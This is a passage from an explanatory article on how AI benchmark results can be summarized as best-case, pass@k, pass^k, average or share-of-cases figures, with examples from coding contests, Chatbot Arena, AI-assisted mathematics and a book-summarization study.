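# Best-case, share-of-cases and average figures in claims about AI capability

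## How the same results support different headlines

Developers, academics and government institutes measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for grading the answers. A large benchmark yields thousands of results, which a press release or policy briefing usually condenses into a single number. That number may be the system's best result, its average, the share of problems on which it reached some standard, or the share it solved on every attempt. These figures can all be correct and still give readers quite different impressions of the system.

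### Cases, runs and the two ways results vary

A case is one item in a test, such as a programming task, an exam question or a patient's record. A run is one attempt by the system at one case. The score is the grade for that run, often pass or fail, sometimes a mark on a scale. Engineers tend to say "task" for case and "trial" for run, as in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

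A system's scores differ between cases because some are harder for it than others. They also differ between runs of the same case because a language model picks each next word partly by chance. When the model works as an agent, taking many actions with software tools to complete a task, a small early difference can lead to a different approach to the whole problem. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran coding agents in twelve configurations, each ten times, on all of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues graded by automated tests. The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Turning the models' randomness setting down to zero did not remove the variation.

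Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the two kinds of variation a formula. Let *x* be the system's expected score on a question, and σ² the variance of its scores across runs at that question (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Then the variance of all the scores splits exactly in two:

Var(score) = Var(*x*) + average of σ²

The first term is variation between cases and the second is variation between runs. Running every question *K* times and averaging the answers divides the second term by *K*. It doesn't change the first term, which can be estimated more precisely only with a larger sample of questions. A later report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), also breaks scores down by source of variation. According to the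 trade outlet ExecutiveGov, the report separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Buyers usually care about the wider population, because their own tasks are not in the benchmark.

### The measures in words

The mean is the ordinary average. The median is the middle result when the results are put in order, and a percentile marks a position in that order, so a tenth of results fall below the 10th percentile. If a system writes five essays and a teacher marks them 20, 70, 75, 80 and 80, the mean is 65 and the median is 75, because the one bad essay lowers the mean but not the median. The upper tail is the best results in the distribution, here the two 80s, and the lower tail is the worst, here the 20.

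For tests with a pass or fail grade, three further measures are common. Pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds, averaged over cases, which is the same as the mean score. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs at a case succeeds, averaged over cases. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* runs succeed, averaged over cases. In practice, testers record more than *k* runs per case and estimate pass@k and pass^k by counting combinations of *k* runs.

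Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* for a test of customer-service agents that rebook flights and process returns. They reasoned that pass@k suits work such as coding, where automated tests can pick out the one attempt that succeeded. An airline's agent, however, gets the same request from many customers and has to handle it correctly the first time for each of them.

### Two agents with the same average

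Two agents could both average 60% on the same ten tasks with different patterns of success. Agent A always solves six of the tasks and never solves the other four, while Agent B has a 60% chance of success on each attempt at any task.

If each agent gets five runs at each task, A still scores 60% on both pass@5 and pass^5, because it succeeds every time on the six easy tasks and fails every time on the four hard ones. B's chance of failing all five runs at a task is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so its pass@5 is about 99%. Its pass^5, the chance of succeeding on all five, is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

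| Figure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average (pass@1) | 60%: "AI solves six tasks in ten" | 60%: "AI solves six tasks in ten" |
| Success rate on the median task | 100%: "On a typical task, AI never fails" | 60%: "On a typical task, AI fails two times in five" |
| Pass@5 | 60%: "Four tasks in ten remain out of AI's reach" | 99%: "AI can now do practically all of these tasks" |
| Pass^5 | 60%: "AI is dependable on most tasks" | 8%: "AI is dependable on fewer than one task in ten" |

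Every headline in the table fairly describes its number. But if one reader saw only Agent B's "practically all" and another saw only its "fewer than one task in ten", they would be unlikely to guess that they had read about the same agent.

In Miller's terms, the scores of both agents have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For A, all of it lies between cases, and for B, all of it lies between runs. A tester who tries each task once sees about six passes from either agent and cannot tell which kind it is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes accuracy scores in general for the same reason, since an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. The practical difference is large. If the four tasks A always fails have something recognizable in common, its owner can route them to a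 person and trust the agent with the rest. B's owner cannot trust any of its output without checking it, but if there is an easy and accurate way to check, B can complete nearly every task by retrying.

Real agents fall in between. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series of measurements, the independent evaluation group METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent on tasks of around two hours. The agent always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Bjarnason and colleagues give all three figures for two coding agents. One built on the model Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. For one built on DeepSWE, the figures were 34.4%, 52.9% and 15.5%. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a newer model, GLM-5.3-Flash, solved 54% of one group of 48 analytical tasks at least once in three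 attempts and 31% all three times.

A common shortcut is to estimate consistency over *k* runs by raising the average success rate to the power *k*. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (Schmid, 2025) does this to calculate that an agent with 70% success has a 34% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The method is right for an agent like B, which has the same chance of success on every task. For A, it would give 8% for five runs, when the true figure is 60%. For Devstral-2, it would give about 10%, when Bjarnason and colleagues observed 49%. An average alone is therefore not enough to determine how consistent a system is.

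### Four kinds of claim, and who wants which

A best-case claim is based on the best of several runs, cases, settings or model versions. Agent B's 99% is one example. Another is when a developer runs the whole test several times and publishes the top score. On a ten-task test, B would pass eight or more tasks in about one full run out of six. A developer who did five full runs would therefore have a 60% chance of being able to announce "80% or better" for an agent whose true average is 60%.

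A share-of-cases claim states the fraction of cases in which a system reaches some standard, often human quality, and the figure depends heavily on that standard. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2023 experiment by Balse and colleagues, in which instructors checked 30 explanations GPT-3.5 had written of bugs in students' programs. The explanations identified at least one real error in 93% of cases and were fully correct in 33%, while half contained at least one false statement. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but a writer with graded outputs from any system can still choose which standard to use in the headline.

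An average claim is based on the mean score over all cases, and its winner can differ from that of a best-case claim. Chen and colleagues had nine teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1 model write feedback on 90 student answers in introductory programming, and three researchers scored the feedback. One assistant often wrote the best feedback, but the model had the higher average score.

The fourth kind, a claim of success on every run, rests on pass^k or a similar measure. It is the hardest to support because it requires repeated runs and because the figure can only fall or stay level as *k* grows.

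A buyer wants to know whether the work will be right and how much it will cost to catch the work that isn't. Anthropic advises using pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect the same behavior every time. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its own measurements, points out that tasks where reliability is critical and the output is hard to check need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. A buyer of an agent like A would also want a list of the tasks it fails, which none of the summary figures provides.

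Forecasters care more about how scores change than about the level of any one score. METR makes the same point about its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent has an estimated 50% chance of completing. It says the important result was the slope of the trend over several years, not the exact figure for a particular model. Forecasters therefore need the same measure, computed in the same way, for each model. If a developer reported pass@1 for last year's model and pass@5 for this year's, agent B would seem to improve from 60% to 99% even if it hadn't changed.

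Regulators have reason to look at a system's best and worst results. If they are worried about a dangerous ability, such as help with a weapon, the best results matter more than the average, because a single success in many attempts may be enough to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that performance depends heavily on the test examples and prompts, so it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a given dangerous task. For a system already in use in a hospital or a cockpit, the concern is the worst results. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation authority's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An average over a few hundred test cases cannot measure a rate that low.

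### Whether the published figures are accurate

The best-known check suggests that developers do not routinely publish false scores on one prominent test. If they did, the choice among measures would be a secondary worry. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond with its own runs. The benchmark has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, on which experts with doctorates score 65%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. From frontier models released between 2023 and 2025, Epoch chose the best performer it had tested from each of eight developers. It then tested whether each published score differed from its own by more than chance would explain.

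OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. For DeepSeek R1, the reported score was 71.5% and Epoch's was 71.7%. The widest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Epoch also found no sign that developers had inflated their scores by having a model answer each question many times and using its most common answer.

The check would have missed a gap of less than about 4 to 6 points, because Epoch's own scores had standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, which is compatible with a slight upward bias. The gap was larger for a model outside the comparison. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch got an average of 55% over 16 runs.

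SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project by the research fellow Sam Donahue, reports a less favorable result across more benchmarks. In 194 matched pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks, developers' own figures were on average 5.0 points higher than independent ones. That estimate needs some caution because language models did much of the matching and an audit within the project found 27 methodological problems. The project's *How We Built This* page also describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical, which does not fit an average of 5.0. Still, agreement could plausibly be worse on benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond, which is simple to administer. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, changing only the software that operates the agent moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Few scores are checked by a second party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers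 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, and for 98.2% of them only one party had reported a result.

Even a five-point inflation is small compared with the gap between 76% and 49%, which are both accurate figures for the same Devstral-2 agent. The choice of figure can mislead even when the figure is accurate. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), the safety researcher Lawrence Chan similarly concluded from reading launch announcements that specific benchmark claims were almost always correct but headline claims often misled. In one of Chan's examples, OpenAI reported at GPT-4o's launch that the model scored 88.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The model reached that score with a prompt to reason step by step. It scored 87.2% under the method used for the competing models' scores in the same comparison. The caption disclosed the prompt but did not make clear that the other models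 had been tested without it.

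## Best-case claims and repeated attempts in coding

Best-case figures such as pass@k are common in programming because automated tests make it easy to grade a hundred attempts at one problem. The problem counts as solved even if only one of the hundred programs works, but a user benefits only if someone can find that program.

### How testers calculate pass@k

The standard method comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). The paper introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python, and HumanEval, a set of 164 short hand-written programming problems. Each problem comes with unit tests, which check that code gives the right output for a given input.

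The obvious way to measure pass@k is to run the model *k* times on each problem and see whether any run succeeds. That gives a noisy score, since each problem contributes only a yes or a no. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead ran the model *n* = 200 times per problem, counted the *c* successes, and worked out what would have happened if they had drawn only *k* of those runs at random. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, and C(*n*−*c*, *k*) of them contain nothing but failures. The chance of drawing at least one success is therefore

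pass@k = 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

and the benchmark score is the average of this over all problems. Suppose a model solves a problem in three runs out of ten and we want pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five runs from ten, and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the true value over many repetitions of the experiment. Any *k* of the *n* independent runs are also independent, so if the true chance of success is *p*, each group of *k* runs has a (1−*p*)^*k* chance of failing completely. The expected share of groups that fail completely is therefore also (1−*p*)^*k*. A simpler estimate uses the observed success rate in 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k*, which gives 83% in the example. This estimate is too low on average, because (1−*x*)^*k* is convex and random errors in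 *x* raise its average.

Pass@k can never fall as *k* grows, because a group of runs that contains a success still contains it after one more run. Going from *k* runs to *k*+1 multiplies the share of all-failure draws by (*n*−*c*−*k*)/(*n*−*k*), which is less than 1 if at least one run succeeded. We can learn little about a model from the rise alone, since someone guessing at random on four-option multiple-choice questions would have a pass@10 of 94%. Models differ in where the score starts and how fast it rises.

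Chen, Tworek and colleagues printed three HumanEval problems and Codex's chance of solving each in one run. The other columns below follow from those chances.

| Problem | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 84% | 100% |
| Reverse a given way of scrambling text | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average | 36% | 63% | 80% |

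With 100 samples, the second problem gets the same credit as the first, although Codex answers it wrong five times out of six. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of all 164 problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists 46.8% for ten samples.

Two pass@k figures for one model may also come from different settings. A mid-sized Codex model did best with its randomness setting at 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for 100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. Pass@k is also a poor way to rank models on small tests. *Don’t Pass@𝑘*, by Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, found that pass@k needed more trials than average accuracy to produce a stable ranking, both in simulations where the true order was known and on recent mathematics competitions. The paper recommends an estimate that ranks models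 exactly as the average does but includes a margin of uncertainty.

### How the good answer gets picked

Chen, Tworek and colleagues stated that pass@k assumes an oracle, a selector that already knows the unit tests. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. It solved 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to choose from 100 samples, and 44.5% when they instead chose the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. A user without tests, such as a programmer using autocomplete, could therefore get only about 7 points of the 40-point gain.

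*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "coverage", the share of problems that at least one sample solves, from "precision", how often one can identify the correct samples. Its best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues from public Python projects. An agent built on the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

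The comparison is lopsided because the DeepSeek model had 250 attempts at each issue and the 43% system had only one. Still, several attempts with a cheaper model can solve more issues for less money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o in the same software solved 24.0% for $39. At the DeepSeek model's price per attempt, 250 attempts at every issue would have cost around $540.

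The larger limitation of the 56% figure is that Brown and colleagues used the same tests to select the winning attempts and to grade them. A programmer with a new bug often has no test for identifying the right fix. The tests were also inconsistent for 34 of the 300 issues, where the same code could pass on one run and fail on another, though Brown and colleagues found similar results after removing those issues.

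*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalyzes the same runs and finds that the share of issues still unsolved after *k* attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to *k*^−0.12. At that rate, halving the unsolved share takes about 320 times as many attempts. For a small Llama model on HumanEval, the exponent was −0.34, so halving the unsolved share would take eight times as many attempts.

Where there are no tests, a common substitute is voting, which means generating many answers and returning the most frequent one. Brown and colleagues tried this with a small Llama 3 model on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 82.9% to 98.4%. Voting, or using a separate model trained to score answers, raised accuracy from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. If the correct answer turns up once in a thousand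 samples, taking more samples makes it more likely to appear at least once but doesn't make it the most common answer.

An imperfect verifier often does better than a vote, but it also limits how often the returned program is correct. If each run has a probability *p* of being correct and a probability *f* of being wrong but still passing the tests, a system that retries until something passes will return a correct program with probability *p*/(*p*+*f*), no matter how many attempts it makes. With *p* at 20% and *f* at 5%, one accepted program in five is wrong, even though pass@k under perfect grading would approach 100%.

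*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling by using HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and a much more thorough set to determine which programs were actually correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. Several weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When each faulty program that passed the original tests carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with computing treated as free, because the problems that need many attempts tend to be the ones where faulty programs pass. With a high enough penalty, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

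A newer paper, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), reports that wrong outputs from *stronger* models pass fixed checks more often. Both this and the earlier finding can be true, although they seem opposed. For example, suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 10% of its errors pass the check, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and 30% of its errors pass. The strong model's errors are harder to catch, but only 7% of its accepted answers are wrong, compared with 29% of the weak model's. The paper recommends measuring a verifier's error rate again whenever the model changes. It also warns against assuming that a panel of AI judges will fix the problem, since adding judges with the same blind spots can make a wrong answer more likely to get through.

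A person choosing examples for a press release can be very good at recognizing the best outputs, but customers use the product without that person's help. If a model writes an excellent short program one time in 50, an employee who looks through 200 outputs has a 98% chance of finding at least one to show. The example is genuine, but a customer's next request still has only a one-in-50 chance of producing an excellent program. A tool that generates many programs and tests them before returning one does the selection for every user, so developers can fairly describe it by its score after selection, provided they include the discarded attempts in the cost of running it.

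### Attempts in programming contests

Coding contests are a useful middle case because they limit how often an entrant can use the official grader. AlphaCode, described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022), generated up to a million programs per problem. It ran them on the few example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% but could still leave tens of thousands. It then ran the remaining programs on additional made-up inputs, grouped those that behaved identically, and submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in all.

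Li and colleagues call this score 10@k, for ten submissions out of *k* samples. On their validation problems, the best version scored 21.0% with a thousand samples and 34.2% with a million. The number of submissions was ten in both cases, so reporting only that number would have left out most of the attempts.

In ten simulated contests on the website Codeforces, AlphaCode's average rank was within the top 54.3%, so slightly more than half of the entrants did better. Without the limit of ten submissions per problem, it reached the top 48.8%, averaging 28.8 submissions per solved problem instead of 2.4. The researchers also estimated that its rating put it in the top 28% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. A journalist could therefore have written "below the median", "top half" or "top 28%" about the same system in the same contests.

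OpenAI's results from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, show the effect of the submission limit even more clearly. The company entered o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra training for the event, under the human contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped them by behavior, and ranked the groups using test results and a learned scoring function. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports its score and what it would have scored under other rules. The maximum was 600 points, and a gold medal required about 360.

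| System | Submissions per problem | Method of selection | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | Random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Grouping and ranking | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | None | 362 |
| o3 (tested later) | 50 | Longest computation | 396 |

The 213 points put o1-ioi at the 49th percentile of contestants. With 10,000 submissions, it would have passed the gold threshold. Its candidates included most of the programs it needed for gold, but its ranking method could not pick them out as the official grader could. Calling the model "gold-medal level" would have been correct about its coverage but misleading about its contest result. OpenAI reported both scores with their submission limits, so readers could see the difference. Its later model o3 passed the gold threshold with 50 submissions, chosen from 1,024 samples because they had used the most computation.

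More recent papers on contest programming tend to state such limits. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) keeps to the olympiad's limit of 50 submissions per problem. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes up to 50 rounds of 40 candidate programs for each part of an olympiad problem, or as many as 2,000 programs per part. In each round, the model also receives the official grader's verdicts on its earlier submissions, so its attempts lack the independence that pass@k assumes. The model solved ten of the twelve problems from the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, enough for a gold medal. It solved eight of them within 100 submissions and needed more for the other two. Many contests penalize entrants for each wrong submission.

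Even carefully stated numbers of attempts are hard to compare across papers, because attempts vary in size. AlphaCode's programs were at most 768 tokens long (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The open-weight olympiad system allowed some of its models up to 120,000 tokens per solution, most of it reasoning, so one attempt could be over 150 times as long. On SWE-bench Lite, an attempt was a whole session in which the agent took about ten steps on average. It can also be unclear what an attempt includes. For its SWE-bench Verified scores, OpenAI wrote in the olympiad paper that models got "5 tries to generate a candidate patch". That could mean five chances to produce a usable patch or five chances to pass the tests, and the second would be a much more generous measure.

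### Choosing between versions of a model

Developers can also produce a best case by testing many versions of a model once each and publishing the best score. The main dispute about this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to rate the models, much as chess federations use game results to rate players.

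*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena before a release and did not have to publish the scores of those they dropped. In the three months before the release of Meta's Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 private versions and Google tested 10. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies on the leaderboard.

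A rating based on a limited number of votes reflects the model's true strength plus some random error, so the highest of many ratings tends to overstate the model's strength. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models from other developers in between. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

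LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It noted that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It also rejected a simulation in the paper that suggested a gain of around 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores themselves. The paper reports that simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in.

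A rough calculation suggests that the gain from luck depends mostly on the number of votes. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score among them would on average be about two standard errors above their true strength. The published margins for the Aya copies were around ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are the usual 95% intervals. The gain would then be a little over 20 points, which is smaller than either simulated figure but enough to overtake several models on a crowded leaderboard.

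LMArena is right that fresh votes remove this kind of error. But it used to announce a model once the model had 2,000 votes since the start of testing, so the score at launch, when most press coverage appears, included votes that had helped the developer choose the version. LMArena has since said that if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive.

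Fresh votes do not remove the rest of the gain, which comes from versions that really are better at pleasing the site's voters. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the public can use the winning version and wants what the voters want. The unpublished scores would still be informative, since a developer whose 27 versions all did well has shown more than a developer with only one high-scoring version. The programmer Simon Willison similarly complained that the site's first reply skipped over the practice of picking the top score and hiding the rest. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time.

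### When one success is enough

For some tasks, the best result is the right one to report. If anyone can check an answer and one correct answer is enough, that answer is equally valuable whether it came on the first attempt or the ten-thousandth. The clearest cases have come from mathematics.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about the unit distance problem. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946, Erdős found a grid arrangement with about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) such pairs, where *C* is a constant. This exponent falls toward 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, but the model proved that some do. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that an exponent of 1.014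 is possible.

Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, checked the argument and published a simpler version with their reactions in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that if a human had submitted the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended it without hesitation. The theorem is true regardless of how well the model performs on average.

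The Jacobian conjecture fell in July 2026, with an answer that is even easier to check. It concerns maps that take a list of numbers to another list of the same length using polynomials. The conjecture held that if a certain quantity calculated from the map's derivatives, the Jacobian determinant, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then the map can be undone by another polynomial map. The counterexample, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, takes (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three numbers:

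- (1+*xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1+*xy*)(4+3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1+*xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4+3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. A reader can check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report a computer-checked version of the argument dated the day of the announcement.

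Finding the map was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calculated that a general map of this degree has 120 adjustable coefficients per polynomial, and that 1,299 unwanted terms in the determinant must all vanish. He concluded that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. So when luck alone could not plausibly have produced a best-case result, the result can be good evidence of skill as well as useful.

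### Failed attempts, cost and human help

These discoveries show that AI models can do such things, but not how often they succeed. OpenAI said it had tried its model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but did not say how many problems there were or how many the model failed to solve. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, wrote that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far had come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. A company that tried 100 problems, with a 1% chance of solving each, would have a 63% chance of at least one success to announce. A company with a 50% chance of solving each could publish the same announcement.

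OpenAI later measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing, which is more than most announcements of this kind include. But the company selected that problem because the model had already solved it, so the success rate across the whole collection could be far lower.

The number of runs also doesn't measure how much searching the model did. Alon and colleagues describe the mathematics as generated "in one shot", but one run of a reasoning model can include many abandoned ideas. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Jacob Tsimerman, also one of the nine, said the advantage of AI models is that they can persist for longer on unpromising paths without getting overwhelmed. That persistence costs money, which matters to anyone who wants to repeat a success. Gowers said that without the usual gains in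 efficiency, solving lots of problems this way might be too expensive.

Human help is difficult to measure too. For the unit distance problem, Gowers reported no human intervention once the model had the problem, although people later used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to help improve the written proof. People had also drawn up the list of problems and recognized which answer was worth sending to experts. Less is public about the Jacobian counterexample. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it in a casual post on X. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. That wording could describe a single request or weeks of expert steering. Tao's article explains the mathematics but doesn't cover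 the number of attempts or the cost.

One way to answer the question about failures is to test a model on a list of problems that someone else fixed in advance. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such a test from February 2026. Specialists set ten research-level problems, and OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and published its proof attempts. Readers knew the number of problems from the start, but the proofs were long arguments in specialized fields that no quick calculation could confirm, so experts had to review them to establish which were correct.

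## Share-of-cases claims and the example of summarization

Automatic tests can check whether a program works, but they can't settle whether a summary of a novel is good. Researchers usually ask people to rate the summaries, and they compare these ratings with those of summaries written by humans. The result is often a share-of-cases claim, such as "AI matches humans 5% of the time". To interpret the figure, a reader needs to know who the humans were, what counted as a match and how bad the other 95% of the AI's summaries were.

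### The book-summary study

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built at OpenAI that could summarize whole novels. It was based on GPT-3, a language model that could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, while a novel often has more than 100,000 words. The researchers therefore divided each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized every passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until it had a single summary of the book. The researchers trained it on summaries written by people and on people's choices between pairs of its own summaries.

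For the main test, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen in training. Two trained labelers read each book and wrote a summary. Each version of the model wrote three summaries per book. The labelers then rated the models' summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7 for overall quality. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model summaries were better.

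OpenAI published its results on summarizing books in a paper and in a blog post, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), with three different wordings of the main claim. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a score of 6, and over 15% received a 5, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones.

| Where | Share | Human standard | Model's average |
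|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | About 5% of books | "the quality of human-written summaries" | Not mentioned |
| Blog post | 5% of the time | The average human-written summary, at about 6 out of 7 | Not mentioned |
| Results section | Over 5% of summaries | Scores that human summaries "sometimes" received | Significantly worse than human |

These small differences can change the meaning. With three summaries for each of 40 books, 5% of summaries would be six out of 120, which could come from as few as two books or as many as six, so "5% of summaries" could mean 5% to 15% of books. The difference in the human standard matters more, because a score that human summaries "sometimes" received could be one that only the worst of them got, whereas according to the blog post, human summaries averaged about that same score, 6 out of 7.

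Wu and colleagues were open about the average. They describe the models in a caption as "still far from human performance", and they write in the abstract that the model matched humans only "in a few cases". But someone who read just the abstract or the blog post would have to guess how good the typical summary was.

The paper's first example, summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, is a best case. According to the caption, the researchers chose the highest-rated of six summaries by their main models and the better of two by humans. A user would have had to read the book to make that choice, and a summary is supposed to make that unnecessary.

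The typical summary had recognizable faults, and many read like a list of events. Because the model saw only one passage at a time, it could also misunderstand what was happening. In *Pride and Prejudice*, it took a request for a character's hand in a dance as a marriage proposal. Errors in early summaries carried over into later ones, and whole-book summaries were rated well below those from any single step. Wu and colleagues advised against using the system where accuracy was important.

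### Working back from a share to an average

With a few assumptions, we can estimate how far behind humans a model is when it matches them 5% of the time. Suppose that the scores of model outputs and human outputs are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Let *d* be the model's average minus the human average, in standard deviations. Then the share of model outputs that reach the human average is Φ(*d*), the area under the standard normal curve to the left of *d*.

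Setting Φ(*d*) to 5% gives *d* = −1.64, so the model's average is 1.64 standard deviations below the human average.

We can also calculate how often the model would beat a randomly chosen human output. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score, so the chance is Φ(*d*/√2). For *d* = −1.64, that is Φ(−1.16), or about 12%. This is higher than the 5% because some human outputs are below average and easier to beat.

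| Model's average compared with the human average | Outputs that reach the human average | Chance of beating a random human output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.64 standard deviations lower | 0.4% | 3% |
| 1.64 lower | 5% | 12% |
| 0.64 lower | 26% | 32% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 0.36 higher | 64% | 60% |

Humans reach the human average only half the time, so a model exactly as good as the humans would score 50%. A reader who sees "matches humans in 5% of cases" may mistakenly compare the 5% with 100%.

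The table also shows that the share doesn't rise steadily as a model improves. Three successive gains of one standard deviation take it from 0.4% to 5%, then to 26% and 64%. Although the first two gains are the same size, the first would probably attract little notice and the second might look like a breakthrough. Forecasters therefore have reason to be careful with a rising share.

The assumptions are only roughly right for the book study. Ratings stop at 7, so if human summaries averaged about 6, their scores could not spread far above that. If human scores varied half as much as the model's, the model would beat a random human summary about 7% of the time instead of 12%. We can also use the two published shares to estimate the model's average rating. If 5% of its summaries scored 6, another 15% scored 5 and none scored 7, a bell curve fitted to those figures gives an average of roughly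 3.5 out of 7, well below 6. That average is much easier to understand than "5% of the time".

### When the human examples are weak

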